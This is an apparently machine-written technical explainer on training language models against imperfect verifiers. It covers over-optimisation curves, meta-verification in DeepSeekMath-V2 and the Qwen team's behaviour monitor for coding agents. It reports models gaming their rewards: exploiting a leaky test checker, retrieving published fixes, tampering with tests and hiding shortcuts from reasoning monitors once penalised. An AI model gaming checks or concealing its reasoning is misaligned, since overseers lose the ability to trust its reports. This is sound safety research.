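- Using easier problems. Training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented a collapse over three passes and matched training with real answers on the full set. The frequency of the majority answer was a good enough guide to difficulty, so this did not require labels.

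Shafayat and colleagues also trained the model on unlabelled test problems before it answered them. This did modestly better than ordinary majority voting and did not cause a collapse. They suspect that because one test set had only 30 problems, the model soon settled on an answer to each. Once all its solutions to a problem agreed, every advantage was zero and training had no further effect, whether or not the answer was right.

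## Training a model against an imperfect verifier

A developer can estimate a verifier's false-accept rate F from a sample of the generator's outputs. If the developer then trains the generator on the verifier's verdicts, the estimate goes out of date, because training favours whatever the verifier accepts, including incorrect outputs.

### How training changes the error rates

Ideal training with a penalty of weight λ for leaving the base model makes accepted outputs exp(1/λ) times as common relative to rejected ones. This applies to wrong outputs too, so the false-accept rate rises to

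**F′ = F e^(1/λ) / (F e^(1/λ) + 1 − F)**

and T changes by the same formula. The table shows the running example.

| λ | T | F | T/F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.1 |

With λ = 0.2, the trained model is right 68% of the time. Filtering its outputs with the same verifier would raise that only to 69%, because nearly all the wrong outputs now pass. A developer who still relied on the verifier's old error rates would expect 95%. Filtering out more of the wrong outputs requires a verifier that makes different mistakes.

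Real training can also end up below the 69% ceiling, because a model can learn a trick on one task and use it on others. Suppose one output in 1,000 uses a trick that always passes, while ordinary attempts pass 26% of the time. In a loop that only filters, the trick accounts for about 0.4% of accepted outputs. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds of one behaviour over another by e raised to the difference in their average rewards. The trick's odds then roughly double every round, so it appears in half of all outputs after about nine rounds and in 98% after 15. It spreads faster on hard tasks, where ordinary attempts pass less often, and more slowly if ordinary attempts improve in the meantime.

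### Over-optimisation curves

The classic measurements of this problem come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Tracking true quality throughout training would require many human labels, so the study used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. It trained proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, optimised generators against the proxies with reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and scored the results with the gold model. With both methods, the gold score eventually fell as optimisation increased.

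For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score over the base model follows

**R(d) = d(α − β log d)**

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain is back to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when the divergence is 20, and by 148 the trained model is no better than the base model. The proxy's score can keep rising past the peak, so the reward alone doesn't tell the developer when to stop.

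*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, when a generator learns directly from preferences without a separate reward model. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the shape is better established than the exact equation. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent the decline.

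It is less clear how much extra preference data would delay the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study varied the amount of data but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

### Random errors and repeatable ones

Two verifiers with the same error rates can have very different effects on training. Suppose a verifier errs at random, so that the chance of acceptance depends only on whether the output is correct. The average reward is then the acceptance rate from the discussion of repair, F + (T − F)Q, where Q is the share of outputs that are correct. As long as T is greater than F, the most accurate model earns the highest average reward, and no trick can beat it. The errors still slow learning down. If s is the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, the correlation between its verdicts and correctness is

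**ρ = (T − F) √(p(1 − p) / (s(1 − s)))**

Detecting a small improvement takes roughly 1/ρ² times as many samples as it would with an oracle. That is 1.9 times as many in the running example and 15 times as many on the harder task with p = 0.01, so even otherwise harmless noise can greatly increase the number of samples needed to learn from hard tasks. If T is below F, training pushes the model towards wrong answers.

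Tests and answer keys usually give the same verdict each time they check the same answer, so their errors aren't random. The errors can still act like noise if the model can't predict them. For example, if an answer key has a misprint on one problem, the model may never produce the misprinted answer. Every attempt fails, so training on that problem wastes computation but teaches the model nothing false. A flaw in the software that runs the tests is more dangerous, because the model may be able to exploit it in the same way on every problem.

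Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models on programming-contest problems using a checker with this kind of flaw. This leaky checker, which determined the reward, let a submission interfere with how the tests reported their results. A strict checker, used only for measurement, ran each solution separately and compared the outputs itself. The researchers counted a submission as a confirmed hack if it contained a known trick, passed the leaky checker and failed the strict one.

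In one version, the models first learned about the test software from synthetic documents, and the instructions during reinforcement learning did not mention cheating. Over 500 training steps, all four models began to pass the leaky checker more often than the strict one. The known tricks explained most of the gap, though the models ended up using different ones. In another version, the instructions described the tricks, and passes on the leaky checker rose while passes on the strict one stayed near zero. Telling the models not to cheat delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it.

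The researchers supplied the knowledge of the tricks, so these experiments show that training amplifies a known exploit but do not measure how often a model would discover one on its own. The strict checker was also imperfect, since most of the Qwen models' passes on it came from programs with hard-coded test answers.

An exploit can also spread without further training. Hu and colleagues gave other models ten passing programs from one of the trained models as references. Confirmed hacks then made up 85% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions and 0.4% of GPT-5.5's. A loop that reuses accepted candidates as examples can therefore raise F for a generator that never trained against the faulty checker. Code review reduced the number of accepted hacks, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

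### Adding a quality judge and a behaviour monitor

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team that develops the Qwen models describes how it tried to control both kinds of error when training coding agents. The basic reward comes from a test suite taken from a real change to a public software project. An automated pipeline restores the project to its state before the change and keeps the tests only if they fail there and pass once the change is applied. This check does not show that the tests match the task description.

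A quality judge, an agent that can read the files and run commands, therefore examines each task before training. It decides whether the instructions are clear enough to work from and whether the tests check what the instructions ask for. Measured against human labels, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91–95% for clarity but only 75–81% for the match between tests and instructions. Poor-quality tasks were much more common among those the model never solved, so a task that looks too hard may be broken. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

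Better tasks do not stop an agent from looking up the published fix. The team had already removed later changes from the project histories and cut off network access where the task did not need it. The agent still retrieved a solution in 4.3% of runs, and those runs passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Runs where it tampered with the tests or the grading software passed less often than average. The team takes the lower pass rate as a sign that its precautions worked, though agents may also tamper more when stuck on a hard task.

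The behaviour monitor works during training:

1. Record the agent's commands, network access, file changes and final patch.
2. Compare the record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original fix.
3. Reduce the reward for runs that match a pattern.
4. At intervals, have a reviewing agent inspect recent runs for new shortcuts, and add recurring ones to the list.

The study calls a passing solution "hacked" if it triggered the monitor and "clean" if it did not. On average over three benchmarks, hacked solutions fell from 28.57% of attempts to 0.56%, while clean ones rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The overall pass rate is the sum of the two.

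| Benchmark | Passed, no monitor | Clean, no monitor | Passed, with monitor | Clean, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |
| Average | 68.8% | 40.2% | 61.1% | 60.5% |

The monitored model passed fewer tests overall, so a developer looking only at the pass rate would have chosen the unmonitored one. Without the monitor, the clean rate fell sharply late in training, even though the pass rate could stay high.

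However, the monitor that supplied the penalty also counted the hacks, so some of the fall in hacks could come from shortcuts that it did not detect and counted as clean solutions. Updating the list of patterns makes this less likely, but a separate monitor or a human review of the "clean" runs would give better evidence. A clean solution can also still be wrong, because it only has to pass the tests.

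### Whether a fixed reward can keep working

*The Verification Horizon* concludes from these results that no fixed reward stays effective as the generator improves, so the verifier has to improve with it. Anthropic similarly reports that reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

This claim does not hold universally. A correct proof checker with a correct formal statement has F = 0, however capable the generator is. Its reward can stop being useful once the model proves everything in the training set, because every advantage is then zero, but the remedy is harder problems rather than a new checker. The study also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every other program whether it behaves as intended. The theorem still allows a verifier that accepts a program only when it comes with a valid proof, though such a verifier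 rejects some correct programs.

The claim is much more plausible for rewards that capture only part of what the user wants, which includes nearly all tests and model judges. In the study's work on web pages, for example, when the judge was given only source code and screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its score. Training with a judge that was given recordings of the page in use, with buttons clicked and forms filled in, produced better results without the growth in length.

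But the main experiment compares training without a monitor to training with one that the team kept updating, so it does not isolate the benefit of the updates. A monitor with a fixed list might have achieved much of the same improvement. Revising a verifier can also make it worse. The team wrote five versions of the instructions for an agent that judges whole programs. The agent picked the best program in a small group 57.9% of the time with the first version, 67.4% with the fourth and 59.6% with the fifth, which had the most detailed rules.

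### Training the verifier alongside the generator

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a generator–verifier pair for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and had experts score a sample of them. A complete proof earned 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof 0.

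The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to write an analysis of a proof and then give a score. If the expert's score was s and the verifier's was s′, the reward was

**1 − |s′ − s|**

provided that the analysis had the right format. This reward has a gap of its own. A verifier that gives a flawed proof a score of 0 earns full marks even if the faults it describes do not exist.

To close the gap, the researchers added meta-verification, which checks the analysis instead of the proof. Experts graded a set of analyses by whether the reported faults were real and justified the score, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted grade. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs stayed as accurate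 as before. Because the meta-verifier's grades were also part of the reward, some of the rise may come from analyses that get higher grades without being better.

The verifier then served as the reward for a proof generator. Before this training, a generator that both wrote and reviewed a proof in one response tended to call it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found errors. Shao and colleagues therefore had it score its own proof and rewarded accurate self-assessment:

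**reward = 0.76 × (verifier's score) + 0.24 × (agreement with that score) × (quality of the self-analysis)**

Agreement is again 1 minus the difference between the two scores. The table assumes that the self-analysis gets full marks for quality.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

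The generator gets a higher reward for reporting an error than for not reporting it, and a still higher one for finding and fixing the error first. But the formula rewards agreement with the verifier even when the verifier is wrong, so the generator loses 0.24 if it reports an error that the verifier has missed.

#### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers had the verifier analyse each new proof several times. Whenever an analysis reported a fault, the meta-verifier checked that analysis several times, and the majority result decided whether it passed. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score passed, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof received a score of 1. The researchers discarded the remaining cases or sent them to experts.

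Repeated checking can produce labels that are more accurate than any single verdict. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding an error in a proof, at least one of 16 independent analyses will find it 97% of the time, and the verifier can then learn to catch it on the first attempt. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, this procedure labels a proof with that error as correct and trains the verifier to keep accepting it.

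In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no figure. The generator started each round as a copy of the newly trained verifier, which makes the two more likely to miss the same errors.

#### Searching with 64 checks

For the hardest problems, the finished model acted as both generator and verifier. It started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. In every round, it took the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight analyses, preferably ones that reported faults. It then wrote a revised proof for each pair. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

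Huang and Yang's olympiad loop required five clean passes in a row, whereas this rule requires a proof to pass all 64 checks. If the checks are independent, an error that each check has a 10% chance of catching gets through only 0.1% of the time, but an error that each check has a 0.1% chance of catching gets through 94% of the time. A correct proof with a 99% chance of passing each check passes all 64 only 53% of the time.

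People graded the main results, and the model's own verifier graded the rest.

| Test | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, a US and Canadian university contest | Experts | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |
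| IMO-ProofBench, 60 olympiad-style problems | Experts | Ahead of Google's DeepThink on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half |
| 91 in-house problems | Its own verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 olympiad | Its own verifier | Scores rose with more rounds of revision |

The expert grades are good evidence that training improved the proofs themselves. The comparison on the in-house problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained to satisfy the verifier that graded all the models, and its competitors were not. On the shortlisted problems, the proofs the model rated highest also scored well with the verifier, but the model had been trained to predict that verifier's scores.

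The model's proofs for the 20 contest problems it fully solved all passed 64 checks, and it typically identified the real faults in its attempts at the others. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if all 20 accepted proofs were correct, the true precision could be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence.

### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

A reasoning model's written thinking can reveal a shortcut that isn't visible in its final output. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o, with a simple prompt, was very effective at spotting reward hacking by reading a more advanced model's reasoning during training. Developers could use such a monitor in training by lowering the reward whenever it detects reward hacking.

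*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

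Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and the 26% rise reflects the true number, so that it took 126 at the end. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted shortcut-related terms would have shown a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change. The evidence is limited because the affected run was small and not part of any production model. But Hu and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which penalising disclosure also led models to hide what they were doing.

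A model's reasoning can be dishonest even when it is left out of the reward. In the experiments with the leaky checker, nothing in the reward favoured concealment, yet the reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the confirmed hacks by the two Qwen models and nearly all of those by Llama and Gemma. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that when a KL penalty was added, the models still hacked, but their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. This may be because the base model rarely writes about cheating, so a penalty for departing from it discourages such text.

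### Keeping one check out of training

When the same signal is used to train a model and to measure its progress, it can improve either because the model has stopped the bad behaviour or because the model has learned to avoid detection. Researchers cannot tell which from the signal alone. In Google's run, the evidence came from comparing the reasoning with features of the solutions.

Developers can still sometimes train on a monitor's findings. The Qwen monitor examines actions instead of reasoning, and an agent has to take some action to download a published fix. The agent could still find a route that is not on the list. A developer can test for this with a second monitor that is not used in the reward. If both monitors flag fewer hacks, the model has probably changed its behaviour, but if only the first does, the model has probably learned to evade that monitor. Held-out tests serve the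 same purpose for finished programs, as they did in SpecBench.

The second check also becomes less independent each time a developer uses it to choose between models. Picking the run with the best score on it out of 20 training runs is a form of best-of-N, so a run that exploits the check's errors is at most 20 times as likely to be chosen as it would be if the developer picked at random. This favors exploiting those errors much less than rewarding the model on the check at every training step does, but a developer who repeats the selection many times will eventually need a new check.
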